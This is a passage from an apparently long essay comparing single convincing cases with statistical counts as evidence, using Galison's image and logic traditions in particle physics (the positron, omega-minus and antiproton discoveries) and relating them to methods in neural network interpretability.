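# Single convincing cases and statistical counts as evidence in particle physics and in neural network interpretability

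## Galison's two traditions of particle detectors

Subatomic particles are far too small to see, so physicists study them through the traces they leave in matter. During the twentieth century, physicists built two families of instruments to record these traces. One family makes pictures of the particles' paths, and the other produces electrical pulses that physicists count as particles pass. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison called these families the image tradition and the logic tradition, and argued that their users differed over what to accept as proof. Physicists in the image tradition could hope to establish a new particle with a single photograph, while those in the logic tradition needed many events because no single event proved anything.

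Researchers who study the inside of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, face the same choice. They sometimes argue from one case worked out in detail and sometimes from a score over thousands of cases. Physicists disagreed about this choice for decades, and we can learn from their dispute what can go wrong with each approach.

### Pictures and pulses

A fast charged particle knocks electrons off the atoms it passes, leaving a trail of ions, which are atoms with an electric charge. The Scottish physicist C. T. R. Wilson, who had set out to make clouds in the laboratory, made this trail visible with his cloud chamber. *The Biography of the Wilson Cloud Chamber* (Bertozzi, 2019) dates the chamber to 1911. It holds vapour that is about to condense. Droplets form around the ions first, and a camera photographs the line of mist. The look of the track helps identify the particle.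 *Galison's Image and Logic, Part 1*, an episode of the podcast Oddly Influenced, explains that an electron makes a thin track that often changes direction, while an alpha particle (a helium nucleus, thousands of times heavier) makes a thick, straight one. Two later detectors recorded tracks in other materials. Nuclear emulsion is a thick photographic coating in which the particle leaves its track. The bubble chamber, which Donald Glaser invented in the early 1950s, holds a liquid, usually hydrogen, heated past its boiling point, and the particle leaves a string of bubbles in it.

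In *Abbild und Logik*, the German version of the book's opening argument, Galison calls such pictures homomorphic, meaning that they keep the form of the process. He attributes this view to the people who made the pictures, who claimed that the track in the photograph has the same shape as the particle's path.

The logic tradition starts from the Geiger-Müller counter, a gas-filled tube that gives a pulse when a charged particle goes through it. One pulse carries very little information, so physicists wire several counters into a circuit that responds only to certain combinations, such as two counters firing at the same moment or one firing without the other. They can then establish, for instance, that a particle went through one metal plate and stopped in the next. Galison calls this kind of record homologous because it preserves the logical relations between events but not their shape.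 He named the tradition after the "and", "or" and "not" operations of the circuits. Spark chambers and wire chambers later developed from the counters.

Galison's example of a typical logic argument comes from cosmic-ray experiments of the 1930s, in which experimenters put one counter above a bar of gold and another below it. If both counters fire together, a particle may have gone through the gold, but two unrelated particles can also hit the counters at the same moment. If the counters fire at random *r*₁ and *r*₂ times a second, and the circuit treats any two pulses less than *τ* seconds apart as simultaneous, then chance alone produces about 2*r*₁*r*₂*τ* coincidences a second. With ten pulses a second in each counter and a window of a millionth of a second, that is about 17 a day. Showers of cosmic-ray electrons, in which several particles arrive together, add more. So the experimenter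 has to calculate the chance rate and look for an excess over it. Chance counts of this size vary by about four from day to day (the square root of 17), so a day with 20 coincidences is unremarkable. A day with 60 is very hard to attribute to chance, although the record doesn't show which of the 60 came from a particle passing through the gold.

The background consists of events that look like the effect but come from known causes or from the instrument itself. Estimating it is most of the work in a counting experiment, and physicists using the Geiger counter once misjudged it badly. When Geiger made his counter sensitive enough to detect single electrons, it also gave pulses with no radioactive source nearby. Physicists could not explain these "wild collisions" and stopped trusting the device. In 1928, as Oddly Influenced retells the story, Walther Müller found that cosmic rays were causing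 them. The counter had been working all along, and it became cosmic-ray physicists' most sensitive instrument without any change to the hardware.

### The golden event

The image tradition's ideal was what Galison calls the golden event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) quotes his definition of it as "the single picture of such clarity and distinctness that it commands acceptance". A golden event is so complete, and so plainly free of distortion and background, that the experimenters feel no need for further data. Galison's examples include the positron photograph of 1932 and the omega-minus photograph of 1964, but he thinks one from 1973 best shows the force of a single picture.

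In that year, physicists working with Gargamelle, a large bubble chamber at the European laboratory CERN, were looking for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction in which a neutrino strikes another particle and remains a neutrino. Neutrinos leave no tracks, so an electron hit by one should leave a track that seems to start from nowhere. One photograph showed a single electron track like this. Although members of the group had spent years gathering statistical data on the same question, Galison argues that this picture, shown in lecture halls, journals and textbooks, first made many physicists believe in neutral currents.

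Galison notes that many members of the Gargamelle group, which had taken the picture, did not find the single electron convincing. Stray neutrons can imitate a neutral-current event, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some members were persuaded because the candidate events were distributed in space differently from those that neutrons would produce. This is a statistical argument, and image physicists made it with pictures from an image detector. Galison acknowledges that many important results of the image tradition rested on thousands of carefully examined photographs, and that the golden event served partly as an emblem. If one photograph could persuade a full lecture hall, a result based on a hundred thousand of them would seem hard to doubt.

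The logic tradition had no such emblem. A single coincidence between the two counters around the gold bar meant nothing. The encyclopedia quotes Galison as calling arguments from counters "inherently and inalienably statistical".

Physicists could find the same particle with either style. According to Galison, when they treated the results as equivalent, they relied on the premise that one event recorded in full detail carries the same relevant information as partial records of many events of the same class. He calls this a metaphysical version of the ergodic theorem, after the assumption in statistical mechanics that watching one container of gas for a long time is as good as watching many identical containers briefly.

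### Three continuities

Galison argues that the detectors belong to two traditions and are not just separate instruments that different people happened to use. His reason is that three things passed from one instrument to the next within each tradition and seldom crossed to the other.

Teaching was one link between cloud-chamber and bubble-chamber physics. Robert Millikan learned cloud-chamber technique by studying Wilson's work and taught it to Carl Anderson, who took the positron photograph. Anderson taught Glaser, the inventor of the bubble chamber, and many of Glaser's students joined the large bubble-chamber groups of the 1960s.

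The two traditions also required different skills. People who worked with cloud chambers, emulsions and bubble chambers all needed skills in photography, track analysis and the fine measurement of film. People who worked with counters and spark chambers needed skills in high voltage and circuit design. Galison cites an American survey of physics from the early 1970s that described how this difference affected doctoral students. In a spark-chamber group, a student could help design and build the apparatus, connect the computers and write software. In a bubble-chamber group, most of the student's effort would go into programs and procedures for picking out the relevant information from the pictures.

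The third continuity is the style of argument: the image physicists' commitment to the golden event, and the logic physicists' to the statistical excess.

Galison supports his claim that physicists stayed within one tradition with numbers from Edward Barboni's 1977 Cornell dissertation. Barboni classified several thousand papers on the weak interaction by the type of detector used, and looked at which type the same physicist used in the next paper. He called the two types "optical" and "electronic", but Galison relabels them.

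| First paper | Next paper: image | Next paper: logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 2,011 (94%) | 130 (6%) | 2,141 |
| Logic | 85 (6%) | 1,254 (94%) | 1,339 |
| Total | 2,096 | 1,384 | 3,480 |

In 3,265 of 3,480 pairs of successive papers (about 94%), both papers belong to the same tradition. If physicists had chosen the detector for each paper independently of the previous one, and each tradition's total had stayed the same, the figure would have been about 52%.

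Galison acknowledges a gap in this evidence, because a physicist who switched traditions after every 17 papers would also produce a figure of about 94%. He fills this gap with the records of individual careers. Frederick Reines, who with Clyde Cowan first detected the neutrino, had 316 publications by 1995, and only one belongs to the image tradition, a sceptical 1950 test of emulsions. Cecil Powell, who developed nuclear emulsion, worked only with visual methods from 1938 until his death in 1969. None of the experiments in the 270 texts selected for Enrico Fermi's collected works used a cloud chamber, an emulsion or a bubble chamber.

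These figures measure how often physicists stayed with the same kind of equipment. A physicist who has spent ten years learning to build circuits has good reason to keep building them, whatever he or she thinks about evidence, and Barboni's table would look the same even if nobody had held any view about golden events. The few physicists who switched equipment provide better evidence of a difference in argument. David Cline had experience looking for single events when he joined a wire-chamber experiment in the early 1970s, and he wanted to see a few golden events before he would accept that neutral currents were real. Martin Perl looked for individually persuasive examples of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, in an electronic detector, and referred to his earlier work with bubble chambers when he did so. Two cases are not many, but because both physicists kept their standard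 of proof when they changed instruments, they help distinguish that standard from the choice of equipment.

### What each side said against the other

Logic physicists distrusted any proof that rested on a handful of events. One of them said of a picture he had taken himself that anything can happen once. An irregularity in the apparatus, an unlucky camera angle or a distortion in the liquid can produce a striking picture. By the 1960s, Galison writes, these physicists could point to many photographs that nobody had repeated and that had led experimenters and theorists into dead ends.

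Image physicists thought that counters made it easy to fool oneself. A good picture lets the physicist follow the whole process and see what led to what, while a pattern of pulses leaves out most of the process, including perhaps the part where the mistake lies. Image physicists also distrusted selection, because a logic experimenter decides beforehand which combinations of pulses the circuit will keep and can never go back to the rest. A bubble chamber takes a photograph at every expansion, whatever is inside, so the physicist's expectations cannot affect the recording.

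The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this danger from the search for neutral currents, taken from Galison's earlier work. One electronic experiment was first designed to keep an event only if the collision produced a muon, a particle similar to a heavy electron. Such a condition is called a trigger. Charged currents, the effect the experimenters originally had in mind, produce a muon, but neutral currents do not. The trigger would therefore have discarded neutral-current events before they were counted, however long the experiment ran. The experimenters changed the trigger only after others had impressed on them how much the question mattered to theory.

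Logic physicists saw the passivity their rivals prized as giving up on experiment. They wanted to see results while the apparatus was running, change something, and run it again to find out whether an effect was genuine. One complained, in a passage read out on Oddly Influenced, that bubble-chamber physicists took hundreds of thousands of pictures and learned what had happened in the experiment only a year or two after it was over.

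### Two kinds of reliability

Galison analyzes this dispute using the philosopher Hartry Field's distinction between two ways a person's beliefs can be reliable. With what Field calls world-to-head reliability, if there is a rock in front of me, I believe there is one. With head-to-world reliability, if I believe there is a rock in front of me, there is one. A detector has world-to-head reliability if it registers a thing when the thing is there, and head-to-world reliability if the thing is there when the detector registers it.

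A detector can catch every particle of a new kind and still be wrong about most of what it registers, especially when the new kind is rare. Suppose that one particle in a million is new, and that the detector responds to all of these but also, by mistake, to one in ten thousand ordinary particles. Out of ten million particles, it will register the ten new ones and about a thousand false ones, so about 99% of what it registers is false. If the experimenters add a stricter condition that loses half of the new particles but lets through only one ordinary particle in ten million, they will keep about five real ones and one false one.

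On Galison's reading, the bubble chamber is meant to provide world-to-head reliability. Ideally it records every track in its volume, so that physicists don't lose events by selecting too much. Physicists in the logic tradition accept that they will miss some events. They select, and they intervene, for instance by putting a steel plate or a magnetic field in the particle's path, to make sure that what they think is there really is.

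This account fits the detectors better than it fits the arguments physicists make from them. Even when a bubble chamber has photographed everything, physicists still have to work out which photograph matters. A physicist who presents one as a golden event is claiming that the track would not look like this unless the particle existed. That claim rests on the detail in the picture and on some reason to think that no known process could have produced the same detail, rather than on the completeness of the recording.

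### How sharp the division was

Several historians and reviewers have found the division into two traditions too neat. Jeff Hughes, a historian of science at Manchester, made the sharpest criticism in the review symposium *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), in which Galison also took part. Hughes called the division "radically overdrawn" at times, especially for the years before the Second World War. In 1932 and 1933, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini used electronic counters to control a cloud chamber. Their machine belonged to both traditions while these were still forming, but Galison's book covers it in only a short paragraph.

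Hughes also doubted that the famous photographs were as free of selection as their makers liked to think. In 1924 Blackett published cloud-chamber pictures of nitrogen nuclei breaking up under alpha particles. Only eight tracks out of some four hundred thousand could count as evidence of this. The chamber may have recorded everything, but a person then chose the eight, and a reader looking at a single fine photograph would not guess how many were left out. Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, replied that his claim about the reality of particles was historical, and that for a great many physicists of the time the cloud chamber did make atoms and their parts visible and real at once. Max Born even held that a cloud chamber gives better evidence for a proton than an eyewitness has of a man being shot, because the witness cannot see the bullet's path. Galison's reply addresses what persuaded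 physicists, but not whether they should have been persuaded, which is the question Hughes's example raises.

By the 1960s the image physicists had too much data to study one golden event at a time. *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (Galison, 1992) describes how the output of bubble chambers grew from thousands of photographs to millions. Logic physicists, meanwhile, wanted pictures. Alexander Masters, reviewing Galison's book in Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters* (1998), thought they had never objected to images themselves, only to how their rivals obtained and studied them. They wanted an electronic bubble chamber, and from the 1970s they had one, because computers could draw tracks from the signals of wire chambers. In Galison's account the two traditions had merged by 1983, when physicists at CERN announced the W boson using events from an electronic detector.

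Given these objections, the distinction is best drawn between two kinds of argument. It also separates physicists into two camps well in the middle of the twentieth century, but less well before and after.

### From detectors to neural networks

Galison thought that something like his division existed in other fields. He mentions astronomers who disagreed over photographic plates and electronic detectors, and he touches on medical scanning, but he does not extend the division to neural networks. The comparison between his two traditions and neural network research still needs to be justified, and the physics alone does not justify it.

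A neural network consists of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. For each input, every unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. Training adjusts the connections until the outputs are good, and no one decides what a particular unit is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a language model as a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the activations lead from the input to the output, and they often describe what they find in terms of features. A feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of many units), that researchers interpret as representing one concept, such as a city or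 a dog's snout.

Some evidence in neural network interpretability consists of single cases. A feature visualization is an image that a computer has adjusted step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* traces the method to Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues in 2015. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the model's answer. Other evidence consists of scores over many inputs. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations, and report how often it is right. They also propose that a small part of the network, called a circuit, carries out a task, and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behavior.

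Nobody has shown that interpretability researchers divide into two lineages as Barboni's physicists did. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing is older than the research programme now called mechanistic interpretability, which later adopted it, and this suggests separate origins. But the same people may well use both kinds of evidence, so the comparison has to concern the arguments. Unlike Wilson and Geiger, interpretability researchers can rerun the same prompt as often as they like, and they can intervene by changing one activation to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

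## The positron photograph of 1932 and the omega-minus photograph of 1964

Galison counts the positron and omega-minus photographs as golden events. Carl Anderson's cloud-chamber photograph of August 1932 shows a positron, a particle like the electron but with positive charge. A bubble-chamber photograph from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, published in February 1964, shows an omega-minus, a short-lived particle heavier than the proton. Anderson wasn't looking for a new particle, while the Brookhaven group had designed their experiment around a prediction. In both cases, though, the physicists measured several properties of one event and showed that every explanation but one conflicted with at least one of the measurements.

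### How tracks form and what their curvature means

In Wilson's 1912 cloud chamber, which Bertozzi describes in detail, the floor is a piston that drops when a valve opens. The moist air above it suddenly expands, cools and can no longer hold all its vapour. Wilson had found that in dust-free air no drops form unless the volume grows by about a quarter. Just beyond that point, drops form on the ions along a particle's path. An electric field clears out old ions beforehand, and a falling weight fires the lamp just after the piston stops, before the drops can drift.

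In a bubble chamber, pressure keeps the hydrogen liquid above its normal boiling point. When the experimenters release the pressure, the liquid starts to boil along the trails of ions, and cameras photograph the bubbles before the rest of the liquid boils. Liquid hydrogen is also much denser than vapour, so more particles collide inside the chamber, nearly always with a single proton.

Most of the information in a track comes from a magnet around the chamber. A particle with charge *q* and speed *v* that crosses a magnetic field *B* at right angles feels a sideways force *qvB*, which bends its path into a circle. Keeping a mass *m* on a circle of radius *r* takes a force *mv*²/*r*. Setting the two forces equal gives the momentum, *p* = *mv* = *qBr*, and *p* = *qBr* also holds close to the speed of light. Anderson's field was 15,000 gauss, or 1.5 tesla, and part of the track in his photograph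 has a radius of about 14 centimetres. For a particle with a charge the size of the electron's, the momentum is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 1.5 × 0.14, or about 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ kilogram-metres per second. Particle physicists write this as 63 MeV/*c*, where an MeV is a million electronvolts and *c* is the speed of light.

Curvature alone doesn't determine a particle's mass or the sign of its charge. A light, fast particle and a heavy, slow one can have the same momentum, so the physicist needs other evidence to find the mass, such as the thickness or length of the track. Slow particles leave denser tracks and stop sooner. Positive and negative particles bend in opposite directions, but a negative particle going up leaves the same curve as a positive one going down, so the physicist must know the direction of travel to determine the sign of the charge.

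### Anderson's photograph

Anderson ran into this second problem almost at once. He was photographing cosmic rays, fast particles from space, in a chamber he had designed with Robert Millikan at the California Institute of Technology. According to Roqué's *Positron, Discovery of*, by November 1931 he had a dozen good pictures with as many positive tracks as negative ones. The proton, which is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, was the only positive particle that physicists then recognized as a basic constituent of matter. Millikan thought the positive tracks were made by protons moving down, but they were too thin for protons that bent so much. Anderson suspected they were made by electrons moving up.

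Carl Anderson put a lead plate 6 millimetres thick across the chamber to find out which way the particle was moving. A particle loses energy in lead, so its track curves more tightly after the plate than before it. In the photograph of 2 August 1932, the radius is about 14 centimetres below the plate and 5 centimetres above it. The particle was therefore moving upward, and its momentum fell from 63 to about 23 MeV/*c* as it crossed the plate. Given that direction of travel, the way the track bent meant that the particle had a positive charge.

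Anderson (1933), in *The Positive Electron*, used the length of the track above the plate to rule out a proton. A proton with a momentum of 23 MeV/*c* would have an energy (*p*²/2*m*) of only about 0.3 MeV, and physicists already knew from work on radioactivity that such a proton stops after about 5 millimetres of air. The track runs for more than 5 centimetres, ten times as far, without a noticeable change in curvature.

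Anderson then considered other ways to get the same picture:

- An electron could have come down through the plate. It would have entered the lead with about 20 MeV and left with about 60, and he dismissed this as untenable.
- Two unrelated electrons could have left tracks that happened to meet at the plate. The sharpness of the tracks meant that both would have had to arrive within about a fiftieth of a second. Sharp tracks with this much curvature turned up only once in about 500 exposures.
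- A photon, a particle of light, could have struck a lead nucleus from above and knocked out two particles, one upward and one downward. In that case the upward one would still be a light positive particle, so this explanation also required the new particle.

Anderson rejected only the second alternative, that two separate tracks happened to line up, as improbable. He rejected the others as physically impossible. If such tracks occur independently once in 500 exposures, two should appear in the same picture about once in 250,000, and they would also have to line up. Bertozzi cites this figure from the philosopher Kent Staley, who uses it to argue that Anderson's proof was fundamentally statistical.

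The photograph gave only rough limits on the particle's charge and mass. The particle lost about 38 MeV in the plate, or 63 MeV per centimetre, while fast negative electrons lost an average of about 35 MeV per centimetre. Allowing for errors, Anderson concluded that the new particle lost energy at less than four times the rate of an electron. The rate rises with the square of the charge, so the charge had to be less than twice the electron's. He could limit the mass only to less than about twenty electron masses. That ruled out a proton but was far from showing that the particle had the same mass as an electron, so the name "positive electron" went somewhat beyond the measurements.

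In the same paper Anderson reported that 15 of the tracks in 1,300 photographs came from positive particles that had gone through the lead and were too light to be protons. He had six or seven hundred positive tracks in all. In many of them the visible section was too short, or the particle's energy too high, to tell a proton from a positron.

### How other physicists received it

The photograph did not convince everyone at first. Anderson's first announcement, in *Science* in September 1932, relied on three events and included no picture. Roqué writes that physicists were cautious because they disagreed about what cosmic rays were and had seen so little visual evidence. In February 1933, Blackett and Occhialini presented 13 pictures chosen from 700 they had taken with their counter-controlled chamber, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli still had doubts. That spring, several European laboratories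 produced positrons with radioactive sources, which physicists understood much better than cosmic rays. By the end of 1933, physicists had identified Anderson's particle with the antielectron that Paul Dirac had proposed in 1931, a proposal Anderson had not mentioned in his announcement.

Anderson's reasoning about the photograph of 2 August has held up unchanged, but he could rule out only the explanations he knew about. Something about cosmic rays or his chamber might have been producing misleading tracks in a way nobody had thought of. Later pictures from experiments with other sources and chambers made this less likely.

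The golden event showed that positrons exist, but Anderson needed many tracks to find out how common they were. In March 1933 he still thought that many of his positive tracks were protons. A few months later, in *Cosmic-Ray Positive and Negative Electrons* (Anderson, 1933), he counted the drops per centimetre along tracks, measured energy losses in lead, and concluded that most of the positive particles were positrons.

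### The predicted particle

By the early 1960s, physicists had found many short-lived particles and were trying to arrange them in families, partly by strangeness, a whole number assigned to each particle. Strong interactions, which are very fast, leave the total strangeness unchanged, while the much slower weak decays can change it by one.

Nine of the known particles seemed to belong to a family of ten. *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three* (Barnes, Connolly and colleagues, 1964) lists them by mass, expressed as the equivalent energy. Four have strangeness 0 and a mass of about 1,238 MeV, three have strangeness −1 and a mass of about 1,385 MeV, and two have strangeness −2 and a mass of about 1,532 MeV. Each step adds 147 MeV and removes one particle. The next step would be a single particle with a mass of about 1,680 MeV, strangeness −3 and negative charge, which Murray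 Gell-Mann called the omega-minus.

The mass also indicated how long the particle should live. Samios (1994), in *Baryon Spectroscopy and the Omega Minus*, explains that the omega-minus could decay quickly only if its mass exceeded the combined mass of a xi particle and a K meson, 1,815 MeV. At 1,680 MeV it had to decay by the weak interaction and would travel a few centimetres first. So it should leave a visible track in a bubble chamber, and physicists could also list the particles it might decay into.

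Nicholas Samios and his colleagues at Brookhaven fired K-minus mesons, which have strangeness −1, into an 80-inch chamber of liquid hydrogen. A collision that produced a particle with strangeness −3 also had to produce two K mesons with strangeness +1 each, to keep the total at −1. The group took about 100,000 pictures, each with five to ten K-minus tracks, and searched part of the film for the decays they expected.

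### Reading the omega-minus event

The group kept a physicist on every scanning shift, and Samios was at the table when the picture came up. It shows a K-minus hitting a proton. A short track leaves the collision and ends in a kink, where a negative pion (a light, short-lived particle) flies off. Farther on, two tracks form a V, which usually means that a neutral particle has decayed into two charged ones.

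Samios recalls noticing two ways in which the event differed from the decay of a negative xi, which also leaves a track with a kink. A xi decays into a pion and a neutral particle called a lambda, so the V from the lambda should point back to the kink, but this V did not. The pion also had too much momentum to come from a xi. He marked the event for measurement the next morning. While the group was discussing it, someone noticed an electron and a positron starting from the same point, the trace of a photon. Someone else joked that there might be a second pair, and they found one within a minute. Finding both pairs was very lucky, because a photon typically crosses about ten metres of liquid hydrogen before it makes a pair, and the chamber was about two metres long.

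The group interpreted the picture as this chain:

1. The K-minus and the proton produce an omega-minus, a K-plus and a neutral K.
2. The omega-minus decays into a neutral xi and a negative pion.
3. The neutral xi decays into a lambda and a neutral pion.
4. The lambda decays into a proton and a negative pion, which make the V.
5. The neutral pion decays into two photons, and each photon makes an electron and a positron.

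Neutral particles leave no tracks, so the physicists inferred them from the charged ones. If a particle decays into products with total energy *E* and total momentum *p*, its mass is √(*E*² − *p*²), in units where the speed of light is 1. In the V, the proton has a momentum of 1,500 MeV/*c* and the pion 256, with an angle of about 27 degrees between them. Their energies add up to 2,061 MeV and their combined momentum is 1,733 MeV/*c*, which gives a mass of about 1,116 MeV, the mass of a lambda. The group repeated the calculation at each step up the chain.

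| Products combined | Mass measured (MeV) | Expected mass (MeV) | Particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton and negative pion | 1,116 ± 2 | 1,116 | Lambda |
| Two photons | 135.1 ± 1.5 | 135 | Neutral pion |
| Lambda and neutral pion | 1,316 ± 4 | 1,315 | Neutral xi |
| Neutral xi and negative pion | 1,686 ± 12 | about 1,680 (predicted) | Omega-minus |

The first three masses were already known, so the interpretation could have failed at any of these steps before the group reached the new particle. The track positions provided another check, since the calculated path of the neutral xi passed within a millimetre of the kink but missed the original collision by 5 millimetres. The energy and momentum missing from the collision corresponded to an unseen particle with a mass of 500 ± 25 MeV, and the neutral K has a mass of 498 MeV.

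Barnes and colleagues also checked whether a known particle could have made the kink. The masses involved in a decay limit how much sideways momentum a product can carry, however fast the parent was moving. The pion had 248 ± 5 MeV/*c* of sideways momentum. The limit is 139 for the ordinary decay of a negative xi, 192 for a negative sigma decaying into a pion and a neutron, and 236 for the most energetic decay of a K-minus. Of the decays they listed, only a xi turning into an electron, a neutron and a neutrino allowed enough. That decay would change strangeness by two units at once and leave the lambda and the two photons unexplained.

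The lambda might also have been unrelated to the kink, but the group saw no other origin for it in the chamber. A lambda from the chamber wall would have had to travel six average decay lengths before decaying, and only about one in 400 (*e*⁻⁶) gets that far.

Physicists inferred the particle's strangeness from its lifetime and decay products. It lived for about 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, so it decayed weakly and its strangeness changed by one. Its products had strangeness −2, so it started with −1 or −3. A particle of this mass with strangeness −1 would have decayed far too quickly to leave a track, so its strangeness was −3.

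Later measurements support the result. Samios reports that the group revised its mass estimate from this event to 1,675.6 ± 5.4 MeV within four months, as it came to understand the new chamber better. The group found a second omega-minus in September 1964 and had eight by February 1968. The Particle Data Group's *Ω Baryons*, a standard compilation of measurements, gives a mass of about 1,672.4 MeV and calls the 1964 event the "unambiguous discovery".

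### What the prediction added

Physics Today's *Omega minus* (1964) presented the result as strong support for a theory that had accurately predicted the particle's properties. The prediction also helped physicists accept the event. It had fixed the mass, charge and strangeness before anyone saw the picture, so the group could not have adjusted these values to suit an odd-looking photograph.

Physicists had recorded omega-minus particles in nuclear emulsions in 1954 and 1955, years before the prediction. *Ω−* (Hagiwara et al., 2002) lists three such events, two of which Luis Alvarez identified as omega-minus particles only in 1973. One of these two gives a mass of 1,672.1 ± 1.0 MeV, which is much more precise than the 1964 figure. Without the prediction, nobody in 1955 had a reason to interpret the tracks that way.

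A clear photograph that matched a prediction did not always convince physicists. In 1975 Samios's laboratory published one bubble-chamber event as evidence for two particles containing a new kind of quark, the charm quark. No particle was missing from the event, and the difference between the two masses agreed with a theoretical estimate. Samios says that his group and some theorists believed it but most physicists did not. He gives three reasons: physicists had not yet accepted charm or seen a family of charmed particles, a large bubble chamber at CERN had found no such events, and an electron-positron collider at Stanford showed no sign of the extra strange particles that charm should produce. The Stanford experimenters later found charmed particles. The 1975 event and the omega-minus event were both complete and both matched a prediction. The main difference Samios describes, in defending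 his own result, is in what physicists already believed and what other experiments were finding.

### Scanning film and counting pictures

Masters, in Times Higher Education, notes that cloud-chamber groups employed many specially trained women to search thousands of photographs. Scanners looked for kinks, Vs and tracks that started from nothing, and much of this needed only simple tools. In a CERN teaching example with a different omega-minus, the reader lays a ruler from the point of a V to see whether it lines up with a kink. Even after the group had measured the 1964 event accurately, Samios made his own rough reconstruction on the scanning table with templates and protractors.

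Image physicists also counted events in their photographs. Bertozzi describes a 1925 experiment in which Arthur Compton and Alfred Simon tested whether X-rays behave like particles when they bounce off electrons. If they do, the direction of the electron's recoil determines where the X-ray goes next. Of 850 plates, 38 showed both the recoiling electron and a later trace of the scattered X-ray, and in 18 of those the angles agreed with the theory. One plate could not settle the question, because an unrelated electron might appear at the right angle by chance. Bertozzi considers this statistical use of cloud-chamber pictures a challenge to Galison's division.

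In other cases physicists had a striking picture but could not measure enough in it. In 1947, George Rochester and Clifford Butler at Manchester published two photographs, out of about 5,000, that showed strange forked tracks. The tracks matched no known particle, but the two physicists could say little more about what had made them. Their group saw no more forks in 1948 or the first half of 1949, so it moved the chamber to the Pic du Midi in the Pyrenees, where cosmic rays are more intense. Over seven months there, the group found forks in 63 of 10,000 pictures. With that many examples, they could start to ask how many kinds of particle were involved.

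No single photograph could have tested the omega-minus's predicted spin, or intrinsic angular momentum, of 3/2. Spin affects how often the decay products fly off at each angle, but a single decay gives only one set of angles, which a particle of spin 1/2 could usually produce too. *Model independent determination of the spin of the Ω−* (2020) notes that, more than fifty years after the discovery, no experiment had unambiguously confirmed the value. Physicists at the BESIII detector in Beijing settled it using about 450 million decays of a heavier particle. *Production and decay of polarized hyperon-antihyperon pairs* (2023) reports that they picked out 2,507 candidates for the omega-minus and 2,238 for its antiparticle, and that the angles favoured spin 3/2 over spin 1/2 by 14 standard deviations.

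## Counting antiprotons in 1955

Owen Chamberlain, Emilio Segrè, Clyde Wiegand and Thomas Ypsilantis discovered the antiproton, which has the same mass as a proton and the opposite charge, at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. They reported sixty particles that had gone through a row of counters with the expected momentum and speed, but they had no photograph of an antiproton's track. No single detection was enough to establish the discovery, because ordinary particles sometimes produced similar pulses by accident. The group had to show that such accidents could not account for all sixty.

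### Real and accidental coincidences

Most pulses from a single counter don't come from the particle a physicist is looking for. Pengra (2008), in *Counting statistics of random events*, gives the example of a cosmic-ray muon counter, which mostly picks up electrical noise and low-level radiation. A muon has enough energy to pass through the counter and into a second one nearby, so counting only coincidences, when both counters produce a pulse at nearly the same time, removes most of this background.

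The rate of chance coincidences, 2*r*₁*r*₂*τ*, follows from assuming that the counters fire independently at average rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and that each pulse opens a window of length *τ* in which a pulse from the other counter registers as a coincidence. Counter 1 opens *r*₁ windows a second. The probability that counter 2 fires during any one of them is about *r*₂*τ*, as long as this is much less than 1, so there are about *r*₁*r*₂*τ* chance coincidences a second in which counter 1 fires first. Those in which counter 2 fires first are equally frequent, so the total is 2*r*₁*r*₂*τ*.

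With 100 counts a second in each counter and a window of one microsecond, chance produces 0.02 coincidences a second, or 72 an hour. If a physicist observes 120 in an hour, the excess is 48. For counts of independent random events, the standard deviation, or typical size of the chance variation, is the square root of the average, which here is about 8.5. The excess is therefore about 5.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce 120 or more coincidences in only about one hour out of seven million.

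The physicist can now be confident that particles are crossing both counters. As with the counters around the gold bar, though, a single coincidence is not evidence enough. About 72 of the 120 are accidental, so any one of them is more likely to be an accident than a real particle. A 30-second run would give one coincidence on average, but chance alone would give at least one in 45% of such runs, so seeing one is no reason to believe in the particle. Longer runs help because the excess grows in proportion to the time, while the chance variation grows only as the square root of the time. After four hours at the same rates, the excess would be more than 11 standard deviations.

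The formula for the chance rate holds only if the two counters fire independently, so physicists also measure the rate directly by counting pairs of pulses too far apart in time for one particle to have caused both. For a pair of modern detectors, *A Cryogenic Muon Tagging System Based on Kinetic Inductance Detectors* (2025) reports 3.5 accidental coincidences per thousand seconds from the formula and 3.9 ± 0.4 from the count at longer delays.

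Physicists can also make accidental coincidences rarer by shortening the window or adding counters. In the example above, requiring a third counter with the same rate to fire as well would reduce them from 72 an hour to about one every four days.

### A beam with one antiproton in 44,000 pions

Paul Dirac's theory of the electron had led physicists to expect the positron, but they were less sure that the theory applied to the proton, whose magnetism didn't match its simplest form. Steiner, who worked on the experiment as a graduate student, recalls in his memoir *Observation of Antiprotons* (2005) that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber had bet $500 that the antiproton did not exist. Berkeley had planned its new accelerator, the Bevatron, partly to find out. Making an antiproton by hitting a stationary proton takes a beam energy of at least 5.6 GeV (a GeV is a thousand MeV), and the Bevatron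 reached 6.2 GeV.

Chamberlain, Segrè and colleagues (1955), in *Observation of Antiprotons*, describe how they identified the particles by mass. The Bevatron's protons hit a copper target, and magnets steered some of the negative particles that came out into a channel. As in a bubble chamber, the bending depends on momentum, so only particles with a momentum within 2% of 1.19 GeV/*c* reached the end. If a particle has momentum *p* and speed *v*, its mass is

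*m* = (*p*/*c*) √(*c*²/*v*² − 1).

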